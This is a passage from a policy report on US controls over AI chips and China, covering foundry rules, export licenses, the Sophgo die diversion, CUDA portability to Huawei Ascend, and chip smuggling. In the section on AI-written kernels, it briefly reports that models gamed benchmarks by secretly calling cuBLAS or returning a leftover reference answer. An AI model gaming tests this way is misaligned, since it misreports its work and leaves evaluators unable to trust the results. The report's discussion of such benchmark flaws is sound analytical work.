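| 2025 | At most 200,000 | Huawei's capacity for all Ascend accelerators | BIS assessment; method not public |
| 2025 | About 300,000 | 910C accelerators | Bloomberg's sources on Huawei's plans |
| 2026 | About 600,000 | 910C accelerators | The same |
| 2026 | "A few million" | Huawei's capacity for the 910C | US officials' estimate, through the press |

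The estimates for 2026 differ by a factor of three or more, partly because they count different things. A 910C contains two compute dies, each a single piece of silicon, so a count of dies is twice the count of accelerators. Capacity is what a factory could make if nothing went wrong, which is more than it delivers. Bloomberg's numbers also included dies that Huawei already had in stock, which don't show how much SMIC can produce. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would become the bottleneck, in which case extra compute dies would go unused.

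The people who made the estimates also had an interest in the results. Kessler runs the controls, and a low estimate suggests that they work. The high estimate was used to argue for allowing H200 sales to China, since withholding the chip matters less if China can already make millions of competing chips. Neither side has shown its calculations. The estimates cover only Huawei, so China's total output is higher by an unknown amount.

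According to the committee's letter, White House officials reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as NVIDIA's NVL72. Huawei's system links 384 accelerators and NVIDIA's links 72, so Huawei needs more than five times as many packaged chips for the same result. This works around a weak manufacturing process, but it uses more of the factory output and memory that China is short of.

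### The Sophgo case

Sophgo is a Beijing chip designer with ties to Bitmain, a maker of Bitcoin mining machines. RISC-V engineers knew it for the SG2042, a server processor with 64 RISC-V cores. The company also sold accelerators for running trained models.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export rules. According to PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered in Huawei AI*, TechInsights alerted TSMC, which informed the Commerce Department. TSMC then matched the die to a design that Sophgo had ordered and suspended shipments to the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. In November the US government ordered TSMC to stop sending China advanced chips made with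 7-nanometer or newer processes.

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters in April 2025 that TSMC had made almost three million dies that matched Sophgo's design and had probably ended up with Huawei. CSIS, citing government officials, put the number at more than two million. At two dies per accelerator, that is enough for 1 million to 1.5 million 910Cs before any losses in packaging. By Kessler's estimate, Huawei would have needed at least five years to make that many at its 2025 capacity. If these figures are even roughly right, a single lapse at a foundry supplied Huawei with more dies than China could have produced for it in several years.

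The United States responded in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) names 14 companies in China and two in Singapore, most of them Sophgo affiliates. Suppliers need a license to send them anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS presumes that it will refuse applications. BIS also gave the companies the designation that extends US rules to certain foreign-made products. It cited their support for advanced chips that serve Chinese weapons development and surveillance, their sales to Chinese police, and a "risk of diversion to Huawei".

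That last phrase is more cautious than the press coverage. Malay Mail (2025) wrote that a TSMC-made chip had been "illegally incorporated" into Huawei's processor. BIS's notice does not mention the 910B or explain how the dies got into it, and no court has examined the matter. The match between the two designs is strong evidence that Sophgo's order supplied Huawei but does not establish what people at Sophgo or TSMC knew.

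RISC-V played no visible part in the case. The die did the arithmetic for an Ascend accelerator, and Huawei's Ascend line uses its own proprietary instruction set. Huawei already had a design but needed a foundry that could make it well and in quantity, and ordering through a customer whose name raised no concerns was apparently enough to get one. The foundry's ability to refuse orders was of little use when it did not know what it was making or for whom.

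### Counting transistors instead of reading designs

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its foundry rule on the day it listed Sophgo. Until then, foundries had relied largely on what customers said about a chip's performance. Under official guidance, they were also supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS had concluded that these safeguards were not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors also exceed the performance threshold, and a customer can order a modest die and have another company combine it with others in one package. Contracts may forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and even a foundry that reads it can find it hard to tell how fast the chip will be.

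A foundry could read the source code of an open accelerator without breaking any contract, but it would still have trouble working out the chip's performance, and it could not be sure that the customer had left the public version unchanged. BIS chose the process and the number of transistors, which a manufacturer can check for itself.

The rule covers logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, as well as those with a non-planar transistor structure. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a data center accelerator above the control threshold. The count comes from a simple formula:

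approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process fits 90 million, a die of 400 square millimeters counts as having 36 billion transistors, even if the designer left part of it empty. For a package with several dies, the manufacturer adds up the counts.

The original rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

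1. The designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, among them NVIDIA, AMD, Apple and Cerebras. Designers with headquarters in Taiwan or in certain allied countries could count as authorized if they gave the foundry information about themselves and their chips, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
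3. An approved packaging company makes the same attestation.

The limit for products without HBM rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS presumably expects ordinary processors to gain transistors, and HBM is a better sign of an AI accelerator than transistor count alone.

Under this rule, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer because its headquarters are in Beijing. It could still have bought chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors if a manufacturer confirmed the count. For chips with more transistors, TSMC would have needed a license, whatever Sophgo claimed about their speed.

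The November 2026 rule closes much of the remaining gap. It removes the second and third routes for designers in China and many other countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (National Law Review, 2026). A designer there generally has to be approved or authorized before a foundry or packager can overcome the presumption. The foundry must check separately where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it must take account of a parent in Beijing even if the designer is a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change provides oversight of companies that seek to use chip production "in third countries".

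The tightening also affects designers not suspected of helping China. Holland & Knight single out Israel, whose companies cannot become authorized and therefore face immediate disruption unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already approved them. A BIS notice (2026) requires companies in Taiwan and the allied countries to apply for approval by December 31, 2026. Those that apply later count as authorized for only 180 days.

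Like TPP, the transistor count does not depend on the instruction set or the source code's license. BIS would apply the same presumption to three chips with 36 billion transistors each, made on the same process, even if one used NVIDIA's proprietary instruction set, another used RISC-V, and a student group had assembled the third from published cores. The chips would be treated differently only because of who designed them. Openness can be a disadvantage here, because NVIDIA is on the list, while the startup or university that benefits most from free source code has to apply.

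The rule has at least two gaps. It counts transistors only within a single package, so a customer can order many smaller packages and link them on a circuit board, though the resulting system is slower and uses more power. BIS can also require TSMC to report because TSMC needs American equipment and customers, but it has no practical way to make a foundry in China count transistors.

### Six weeks without new American design software

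Unlike factories, chip design tools can be copied, but the United States briefly tried to control them in 2025. In late May BIS told the three companies that dominate the market, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, that they needed a license to supply China. Synopsys halted sales there and withdrew its financial forecast. BIS lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce under which China was to resume approving rare earth exports.

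The episode resembles a natural experiment, because the restriction began and ended abruptly for reasons that had little to do with the state of Chinese chip design. But six weeks is too short to measure its effect on the number of finished Chinese chips. An advanced chip takes a year or more to design, and Chinese engineers could keep using the software they had already installed, so a drop could not be expected by July.

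The vendors do have some control over installed copies, because they sell the software for limited periods with electronic keys that expire. The Bureau of Industry and Security had clarified its controls on such keys in a December 2024 rule. A ban of two or three years would have left Chinese designers without renewed keys, fixes, or the updates that match a tool to each new factory process. Some would have turned to unauthorized copies, and others to Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean, whose tools cover only part of the work for the most advanced chips.

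The restriction alarmed vendors and customers within days, but its effect on Chinese capabilities remains unknown. The United States lifted it in exchange for Chinese minerals that American manufacturers needed. A control point can be technically sound and still not last if the other side controls something of equal value.

### Open design tools and AI-assisted design

If the vendors withdrew for good, designers could turn to open-source tools such as OpenROAD. Users have sent several hundred designs made with it to factories, mostly for old processes, and its developers report use on processes down to 12 nanometers. Access to process information limits OpenROAD as much as the software does, because a tool needs the foundry's design kit. The kits for real processes that anyone may download come from SkyWater, GlobalFoundries and the German institute IHP, and cover 130 and 180 nanometers.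 Researchers also use OpenROAD with ASAP7, a public 7-nanometer kit, but it describes an imaginary process.

The 12-nanometer process that an open tool can handle is far behind those TSMC uses for current accelerators, but it falls well within the foundry rule, which begins at 16/14 nanometers. A company could therefore, in principle, design a controlled chip without commercial tools. The chip would be slower and less efficient than one a competitor designed with Synopsys software, and the company would still need the foundry's confidential kit. The foundry deals with the customer when it provides the kit and again when it receives the order.

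AI could also make chip design cheaper by doing part of the engineers' work. In 2023, researchers at New York University wrote the source code of a small 8-bit processor in conversation with GPT-4 and had the chip made on SkyWater's 130-nanometer process. Google has used its AlphaChip system to arrange the blocks on several generations of TPUs, although other specialists dispute how far it outperforms conventional software. These examples cover a very simple processor and one step in a long design process. Designing a complete data center accelerator also involves paying for months of verification and a set of manufacturing masks, and neither example establishes that the whole design has become cheaper.

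AI systems have improved greatly since both projects, so the saving may well be larger now. Cheaper design would bring more customers to the foundries, many of them unknown to BIS. More customers would then need checking, but the number of factories would stay the same.

### Requests for American chips

Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's license records for AI chip exports to China on November 19, 2026. According to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved about 879,000, roughly one in four. The chips included NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged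 Chinese military-backed companies.

In six months, Chinese companies requested millions of finished chips from American companies, more than five times the 600,000 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned for all of 2026. They wanted these chips at prices that included a 25% fee to the US government, even though RISC-V was free throughout that time, as were Gemmini and every other published core.

Requests can exceed purchases, however, because an applicant that expects to be cut back has a reason to ask for more than it needs, and the same buyer can appear under several suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) lists 75,000 NVIDIA chips for Tencent and about as many AMD chips for a Tencent subsidiary. The same number appears for Alibaba and the ride-hailing company DiDi, so it looks more like a ceiling than a measure of what each company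 wanted. Even if half of the 3.4 million were duplicates or padding, the rest would exceed Bloomberg's figure for Huawei's planned output.

Very few of the approved chips arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had clearance by May, but none had received an H200. In July Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun in very small numbers. NVIDIA has since stopped the shipments. The approvals therefore added little to China's computing power, and its companies received fewer chips than they had asked for.

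A shortage of factories is only one reason for the demand for American chips. Many developers have also written their programs for NVIDIA's software and would rather not rewrite them. The license records do not separate these two reasons.

### Whether open designs wear out the remaining limits

Free chip designs might help China build factories, even if they cannot replace factories today. Free instruction sets and cores let more Chinese companies design chips. Those companies place orders with Chinese foundries, which gain revenue and experience and buy Chinese equipment. After some years, China could make what it now imports. If so, leaving designs free would gradually weaken a policy of blocking factories.

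Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports from a RISC-V conference in Shenzhen that SpacemiT has introduced the V100, a 46-core server processor that runs at up to 2.4 gigahertz. It may be the first general-purpose processor to fully meet the RISC-V server specifications. A competitor, Lanxin Computing, combines 48 RISC-V cores with AI computing engines in its LX500 and is adapting its software to models such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

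The V100, however, is a host processor. A Chinese data center could use it in place of Intel or Arm processors but would still need an accelerator like the H200. The LX500 has AI engines, but Lanxin proposes it for office assistants, document search and industrial inspection, which require far less computation than training a leading model. Global Times gives no production numbers for either chip and names no foundry. An industry professional told the newspaper that customers may not switch if adapting their software costs too much, even when the new chip is technically better.

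Openness explains less about where chips are made. The strongest push toward Chinese factories comes from US restrictions, as AFP's *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* illustrates. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors in autumn 2026 that Chinese AI developers would have to rely more on domestic chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next models on Huawei's accelerators, and Alibaba's chief executive said his company was training the next Qwen models on its own chips. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, called the new restrictions a short-term "total lockdown" that had made everyone more determined to replace foreign chips. Huawei became the largest Chinese supplier with a proprietary instruction set, so SMIC would have had its orders even if RISC-V had never existed.

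Analysts have long disagreed about whether export controls encourage China to develop its own technology. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records the view that they do, and that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones. It also records the reply that sales would fill gaps in China's supply. The report notes that China's policies already sought self-reliance and that they restrict foreign firms' access to the market as Chinese firms become more capable. On that reading, China would try to replace American chips under either policy, and the controls mainly affect how quickly it can do so and how much it suffers in the meantime.

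Open designs probably help China replace foreign host processors and small accelerators somewhat faster, because Chinese companies can make adequate versions on processes they already have. There is little sign so far that open designs bring China closer to an EUV machine or a supply of HBM, which depend on optics, materials and years of manufacturing experience that the designs do not supply. The case that open designs ease these limits would be stronger if a Chinese foundry mass-produced a data center accelerator from published source code and the income paid for better equipment.

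Congress's next measure targets chipmaking equipment. In February 2026 Mast and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on all chipmaking equipment and parts "that China cannot produce indigenously", according to Business Standard. They also noted that China's imports of foreign machines had accelerated. The Match Act takes up this approach. Maggie Eastland reported in December 2026 that it would further restrict sales to China by companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. US officials would first negotiate with allies, and the administration would then have to apply the controls abroad.

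The maintenance provision was the most contested. An earlier version would have barred foreign suppliers from servicing restricted machines already in China. The version headed for the annual defense bill would allow this with US permission. That is a concession, because SMIC's advanced production depends on imported machines that need regular maintenance, but the US government would still decide whether to allow the work each time. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, which helps to explain the resistance to the maintenance restrictions.

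If the lawmakers' criterion limits the controls to what China cannot make, the list will shrink as Chinese companies learn to build the machines on it. Whether Chinese chip designers use open or closed source code does not affect this. As of December 4, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the Match Act in the defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

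## What porting and training results show about open accelerator software

Part of the demand for American chips comes from software. Most AI developers have built their programs on CUDA, which NVIDIA introduced in 2006 and which produces code only for NVIDIA's chips. A company that cannot leave CUDA has to keep buying from NVIDIA, and the US government decides where NVIDIA may sell. Open software could reduce this dependence on NVIDIA without anyone building a new factory.

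### Why programs stay on CUDA

CUDA includes an extended version of the C++ language, a compiler and a large set of libraries. People who build models in PyTorch rarely see any of it. PyTorch passes matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for linear algebra, and uses NCCL, another NVIDIA library, to exchange results between GPUs.

The tie between software and chip becomes obvious when a developer needs a calculation that the libraries lack and has to write a kernel. *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, an enthusiastic article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes senior engineers spending weeks on a thousand or more lines of such code. With a poor kernel, a chip may deliver only a fifth of its capacity because its compute units are waiting for data. Engineers tune a kernel to one chip's memory sizes and instructions, so much of that tuning is useless on another chip.

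An open-source kernel can still depend on one vendor's hardware and software. DeepSeek released DeepGEMM, its matrix multiplication library, as open source, but the original version requires the CUDA toolkit and an NVIDIA GPU from one of two recent generations.

Competitors have tried to replace CUDA for more than a decade. The Daily Upside's *DeepSeek, Huawei Challenge the Software Powering Nvidia's AI Dominance* lists Intel's oneAPI, the OpenCL standard and AMD's ROCm, none of which has won over most developers. ROCm is the most relevant because AMD publishes most of its source code and PyTorch runs on it. Its programming language, HIP, is so close to CUDA that a tool can convert much of a program automatically. The converted program still needs kernels tuned for AMD's chips, and these tend to come later. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek's V4 model ran poorly on ROCm in the first days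 after its release, but AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by day 26. NVIDIA had trouble too, and SemiAnalysis had to repair code in one of its libraries.

The host processor is easier to replace than the accelerator. On September 15, 2026, the RISC-V designer SiFive and AMD demonstrated ROCm on a server with RISC-V host processors and AMD GPUs, according to the news site Libnanews. In August, SiFive had announced that CUDA works on its BigSky development server with NVIDIA GPUs. Both servers still need GPUs from AMD or NVIDIA. SiFive and AMD spoke of further optimization for their system, and BigSky is for testing and porting software.

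### One matrix multiplication on two chips

Portable languages are meant to spare developers from rewriting each kernel for each chip. The best known is OpenAI's Triton. TileLang, started by a team at Peking University, gives programmers more control over where data is stored. In both languages, programmers write a calculation in terms of tiles, rectangular pieces of a matrix small enough to fit into a chip's fast memory.

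Suppose that a developer wants to multiply two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers. A TileLang program could do it as follows:

1. It divides the result into tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, which makes 1,024 tiles.
2. For each tile, the command `T.copy` loads a piece of each input matrix, 64 numbers deep, into fast memory.
3. `T.gemm` multiplies the two pieces and adds the product to a running total. After 64 such steps the tile is complete.
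4. `T.Pipelined` makes the chip load the next pieces while it multiplies the current ones.
5. A final `T.copy` writes the finished tile to main memory.

According to the article in 雷峰网, such a program takes a little over 30 lines, compared with more than 500 in CUDA. As *TileLang* (2025) explains, the compiler first turns the program into a syntax tree and then into the intermediate format of TVM, an existing open-source compiler. Up to this point, only the choice of tile size depends on the chip. A "back end" written for one family of chips then completes the compilation.

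On an NVIDIA H100, the back end places the input pieces in the fast memory of one of the chip's 132 compute units. A group of 128 threads then issues WGMMA, the H100's instruction for multiplying tiles, and the running total stays in the threads' registers. With 1,024 tiles for 132 units, the chip needs eight rounds, and some units are idle in the last one.

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Huawei's Ascend 910B2 as having 24 core groups, each with a matrix unit (the "cube"), vector hardware for other arithmetic, and several engines that only move data. The numbers pass from main memory into a first buffer, and a transfer engine moves them to two smaller buffers beside the cube. The cube leaves its total in another buffer, and a separate unit writes the total to main memory, first adding a bias or rescaling it if the program specifies it. These units run at the same time,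 so the back end must also insert signals that stop the cube from starting before its data arrives. The cube multiplies blocks of 16 by 16, so one pass through step 3 takes 256 cube operations. The 24 groups need 43 rounds for the 1,024 tiles.

A kernel's arithmetic, tiling and order of steps carry over between the H100 and Ascend. Its instructions, data placement and synchronization do not, but back-end developers write these once for each chip family, not for every kernel. Speed carries over less reliably. Ascend's transfer engines reach full bandwidth only when each row of a matrix fills a multiple of 512 bytes. A matrix 4,096 numbers wide meets this condition, but adding one column breaks it. A tile size that suits the H100 may also fit badly into Ascend's buffers, so developers who care about speed will choose it again for each chip.

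Ported code also still depends on the vendor's own software. The installation guide for Triton-Ascend, a version of Triton for Huawei's chips, has users run Triton's standard vector addition example, but they must first install Huawei's driver and CANN software. Besides porting kernels, developers of a training program must replace NCCL with HCCL, Huawei's library for communication between chips, which has different interfaces and handles faults differently. According to 雷峰网, an error there can ruin a training run without warning.

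### CANN and the release of September 30, 2026

CANN is Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, and developers have complained about it for years. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* repeats a Huawei researcher's remark, first reported by the Financial Times, that CANN made Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use. In August 2025 Huawei announced that it would open CANN. It later promised to publish most of the code by the end of that year, though for the compiler it promised only open interfaces.

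Developers can now read and reuse much of Huawei's CANN software. The public repositories contain Huawei's own kernels and CATLASS, a set of templates for matrix multiplication that gained examples for the new Ascend 950 in April 2026. Huawei released at least some of this material under its own license, the CANN Open Software License Agreement. Huawei still controls the lower layers, and its *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* list which versions of its driver package each CANN release works with.

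On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the software it uses on NVIDIA's chips. TileLang, which many headlines presented as a new Chinese rival to CUDA, had been public since January 2025, and a separate project had connected it to Ascend chips a year before the announcement. As Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* explains, the update added native support for the Ascend 950, including automatic scheduling and synchronization. Only two code repositories were new. DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices, and DeepEP-Ascend moves data between chips for mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network. The other three components, FlashMLA, TileKernels and DeepSelect, were existing projects with new code for Ascend.

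DeepSeek kept the programming interfaces of the NVIDIA versions, so a program that calls DeepGEMM can call DeepGEMM-Ascend in nearly the same way. The code behind the interface can be entirely different, so this kind of portability does not require a portable language. *DeepGEMM Compatibility Wrapper (deep-gemm)* does the same for chips from Moore Threads, another Chinese GPU maker. According to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, DeepSeek says it wrote most of the kernels for training its V4 models in TileLang, and that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version.

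DeepSeek says it reached 99.8% of the Ascend 950DT's theoretical peak in 16-bit matrix multiplication under certain conditions, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. Outsiders cannot yet repeat DeepSeek's measurement because, as TechRadar notes, the company ran its benchmarks on a proof-of-concept kit that is not publicly available. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how fast a whole training run would be, because matrix multiplication is the calculation that suits an accelerator best. On the older 910B2, Gao and colleagues found that matrix arithmetic limited the speed of only 11% of their 1,060 test cases, while data movement limited 63%.

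Few people can use the new libraries so far. DeepGEMM-Ascend requires an Ascend 950 and version 9.20 of CANN, so owners of Huawei's earlier accelerators cannot use it. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on supercomputing hardware, lists the 950 as in commercial use by September 2026. Shortly after the release, DeepGEMM-Ascend had 515 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, while the NVIDIA version had 8,522. DeepEP-Ascend had 224, while its NVIDIA version had more than 10,200. Stars measure users' interest in a project rather than their use of it, and the NVIDIA versions were released about a year and a half earlier, so these numbers are mainly a baseline for later comparison.

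### Training runs on Ascend and AMD chips

The usual measure of a training run's efficiency is model FLOPs utilization (MFU). It is the rate at which the run performs the arithmetic the model strictly requires, divided by the combined theoretical peak rate of all the chips. Waiting for data, exchanging results and repeating calculations all lower it.

Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) is the most detailed published account of a large training run on Ascend. It describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips at a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 30.0%, up from 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. Huawei's engineers got most of the improvement from better communication and memory management, for instance by sending data between machines once and then distributing it inside each machine, where the links are faster. The later *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports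 a further relative gain of 35% for a smaller model.

| Run | Chips | MFU | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, before optimization | About 4,000 Ascend | 18.9% | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, after optimization | About 6,000 Ascend | 30.0% | Huawei |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, part of training | Ascend, number not published | Not published | – |
| Test with a 1-trillion-parameter model, 2023 | 3,072 AMD | About 32% | Oak Ridge National Laboratory |
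| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | Up to 16,384 NVIDIA H100 | 38–43% | Meta |

Llama 3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every piece of text and is easier to run efficiently than a mixture of experts, so the gap between 30% and 38–43% overstates Ascend's disadvantage. However, the Pangu result is also better than a typical user could expect, because Huawei's engineers designed the model for the chip. They simulated about 10,000 possible shapes on the Ascend 910B and chose dimensions in multiples of 256, which divide evenly into the cube's 16-by-16 blocks. The run shows that Ascend can train a very large model when the people who know the chip best choose the model, but a developer with an existing design for NVIDIA's chips would start without that advantage.

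The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, had failed to complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to NVIDIA for training. Tom's Hardware later reported Huawei's claim that, by April 2026, its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash, the lighter of DeepSeek's two V4 models. Neither company is known to have published which part, how many chips it took or how well they performed, so "part" could mean anything from a short final stage to most of the work.

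DeepSeek has also reportedly ordered at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for $2.56 billion. 雷峰网, citing Bloomberg, says the chips will mainly run finished models, and in September it described DeepSeek's training as still mostly on NVIDIA. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that training on Chinese chips was one of the company's biggest bets and had to succeed. AFP has more recently reported that DeepSeek is training its next models on Huawei's chips, which, if correct, means that this effort has begun. The 2025 failure is therefore poor evidence of what Ascend can do now, but nobody outside DeepSeek and Huawei has measured how well it now handles training.

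AMD's record is easier to inspect. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice in 2024, once on NVIDIA GPUs and once on AMD GPUs in the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. It used the same code both times and got nearly the same evaluation results. This is the cleanest available test of portability because little else changed between the runs. In 2025 the American company Zyphra trained a small mixture-of-experts model, ZAYA1, on 1,024 AMD MI300X chips. Oak Ridge's engineers tested models of up to a trillion parameters on the Frontier supercomputer, but they measured speed in short runs and did not train a model to completion. Completed public training runs on AMD chips have thus been much smaller than those for Llama 3 or Pangu Ultra MoE.

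Portable software was enough for a 7-billion-parameter model, but the published successes on thousands of chips depended on specialists who tuned communication and memory for one kind of hardware. TechRadar, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that Huawei still sends teams of engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move CUDA code and keep it running. Few smaller customers could expect such help.

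### AI systems that write kernels

AI could do some of the specialists' work. Researchers test this by asking a model to write a kernel, then compiling it, comparing its output with a reference and measuring its speed.

In July 2025, language models could rarely write correct kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) covers 285 tasks for NVIDIA GPUs, Ascend chips and Google's TPUs. Each model saw one example, a kernel for addition. The best model on Ascend, DeepSeek-V3, produced a correct kernel at the first attempt in 2.5% of the tasks. Most failures were compilation errors, which the paper attributes to the models' limited exposure to Ascend C, Huawei's kernel language. If that is right, Huawei's publication of its own kernels should help, since future models can learn from them.

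Success rates rose quickly once researchers gave the models feedback. Gao and colleagues survey several such projects. One, EvoKernel, let models build up a memory of earlier attempts and raised the share of correct kernels from 11% to 83% on an Ascend version of an NVIDIA benchmark. Another, AscendKernelGen, trained a model on worked examples and on feedback from real chips. Before training, none of the model's kernels for medium-difficulty tasks compiled; after training, at least one of ten attempts compiled for 95.5% of the tasks, though this figure does not measure whether the kernels were correct. *AscendCraft* (2026) has the model write in a simpler intermediate language, then translates the result into Ascend C. Its correctness rate counts only kernels that compiled, while other benchmarks count every attempt, so the systems' headline percentages are not directly comparable.

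Zhang, Li and colleagues at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute tested newer models in *AscendGYM* (2026). They gave coding agents 17 working Ascend kernels from real AI programs and up to 80 attempts to make each one faster. GPT-5.6 produced correct code for all 17 with each of three agent programs. Claude Opus 5, working through Claude Code, sped up every kernel and more than doubled the speed of seven. But about 70% of the combinations of model and agent program achieved an average speedup of less than 1.2×. Speedups depended heavily on the agent program, and GPT-5.6 averaged 1.69× with one and 1.05× with another.

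Comparing 2.5% in 2025 with 17 out of 17 in 2026 would exaggerate the progress, because the first test asked for a new kernel in one attempt, while the second supplied a correct one and allowed many revisions. The 17 tasks are also the easiest of the 48 in *AscendGYM*, which includes complex attention kernels that its creators have not yet reported on. Some high scores on other benchmarks are wrong. On an NVIDIA benchmark, models have submitted kernels that secretly called cuBLAS, or that did nothing and returned the reference answer left in memory. Gao and colleagues designed a benchmark with 80 hidden test cases per task to catch such tricks, but had published no model scores with it by July 2026.

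Despite these reservations, current models can clearly write and improve Ascend kernels, which they could barely do in mid-2025. This reduces the work of leaving CUDA, whether or not the developer uses a portable language. None of these benchmarks tests porting a complete training program, where errors in communication between thousands of chips are harder to find than a wrong number in one kernel.

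### What closed software contributed to oversight

NVIDIA has used its closed software to control customers for commercial reasons. CUDA's license forbids users from reverse engineering its output to run it on other companies' chips. Since 2017, the license for NVIDIA's consumer graphics drivers has banned their use in data centers, except for cryptocurrency work. This ban pushes AI companies toward more expensive products.

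NVIDIA also tried a technical limit in 2021, when it halved the speed at which a new consumer card, the RTX 3060, could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. The driver, firmware and chip worked together to detect mining. Within weeks NVIDIA mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit, and by the following year mining software could get around it completely. This is the closest example to a real trial of restricting a workload through closed accelerator software. It suggests that such a limit works for a time and that owners with money at stake will look for a way around it.

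Closed software has done very little for public oversight. No government is publicly known to have used CUDA's license, updates or drivers to find out who was training a large model or to stop them. Anyone, including the owner of a smuggled GPU, can download CUDA and the drivers from NVIDIA's website. If NVIDIA refused a customer updates, that customer's GPUs would keep working with the old version.

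Portability therefore removes a potential safeguard more than a working one. It mainly weakens the indirect leverage that CUDA gave the United States over companies with no practical alternative to NVIDIA. That leverage is weakest over laboratories such as DeepSeek, which have the resources to write kernels for a second chip. It remains strong over the many developers who use CUDA by default, and The Daily Upside doubts that many of them will switch to TileLang. Better software also does not get DeepSeek more Ascend chips if Huawei cannot make enough.

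The layer best suited to enforcing a limit, the firmware and drivers, is closed on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. A TileLang program still needs NVIDIA's signed firmware to run on an H100 and Huawei's driver to run on Ascend. When a Chinese company moves its work from NVIDIA chips to Huawei's, control over that layer passes from a company under American law to one under Chinese law. The Chinese government could then ask Huawei for the kind of reporting function that the US government never obtained through CUDA.

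Defenders of open software can reply that NVIDIA benefits from it too. DeepSeek proved TileLang on NVIDIA's chips first, and CUDA remains TileLang's most complete back end. Senator Warner worries about Chinese firms in the PyTorch Foundation, but most of NVIDIA's customers rely on PyTorch. If the US government discouraged American companies from working on such projects, it would hurt those customers.

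Common software could even make some oversight easier. The multiplication in the example above takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations on either chip, and the compiler knows the sizes of the matrices. A reporting tool in TileLang or PyTorch could add up these counts over a whole training run and give an auditor one total for a data center with chips from several makers. With closed software, each vendor would have to build its own tool, and the auditor would have to reconcile the results. But anyone can delete the reporting code from an open program and recompile it, so the tool would suit a company that wants to prove its compliance. To detect a training run that a company wants to hide, an overseer would need separate proof of which software ran. The attestation that accelerators now offer covers the firmware, not the compiler or the training program.

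## What field tests show about locating chips after sale

A foundry can refuse to make an accelerator and an exporter can refuse to ship it, but neither can see where it goes after delivery. US officials have mostly relied on paperwork and occasional visits to check whether chips remain at the destination named in the export license, and smugglers have learned to prepare for both.

### Smuggling cases

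In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The three had ties to the server maker Super Micro, and one was an executive there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) summarizes the indictment, which alleges that the defendants showed inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers because the real servers had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A broker has since pleaded guilty in New York over the diversion of $2.5 billion of servers, apparently in the same case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

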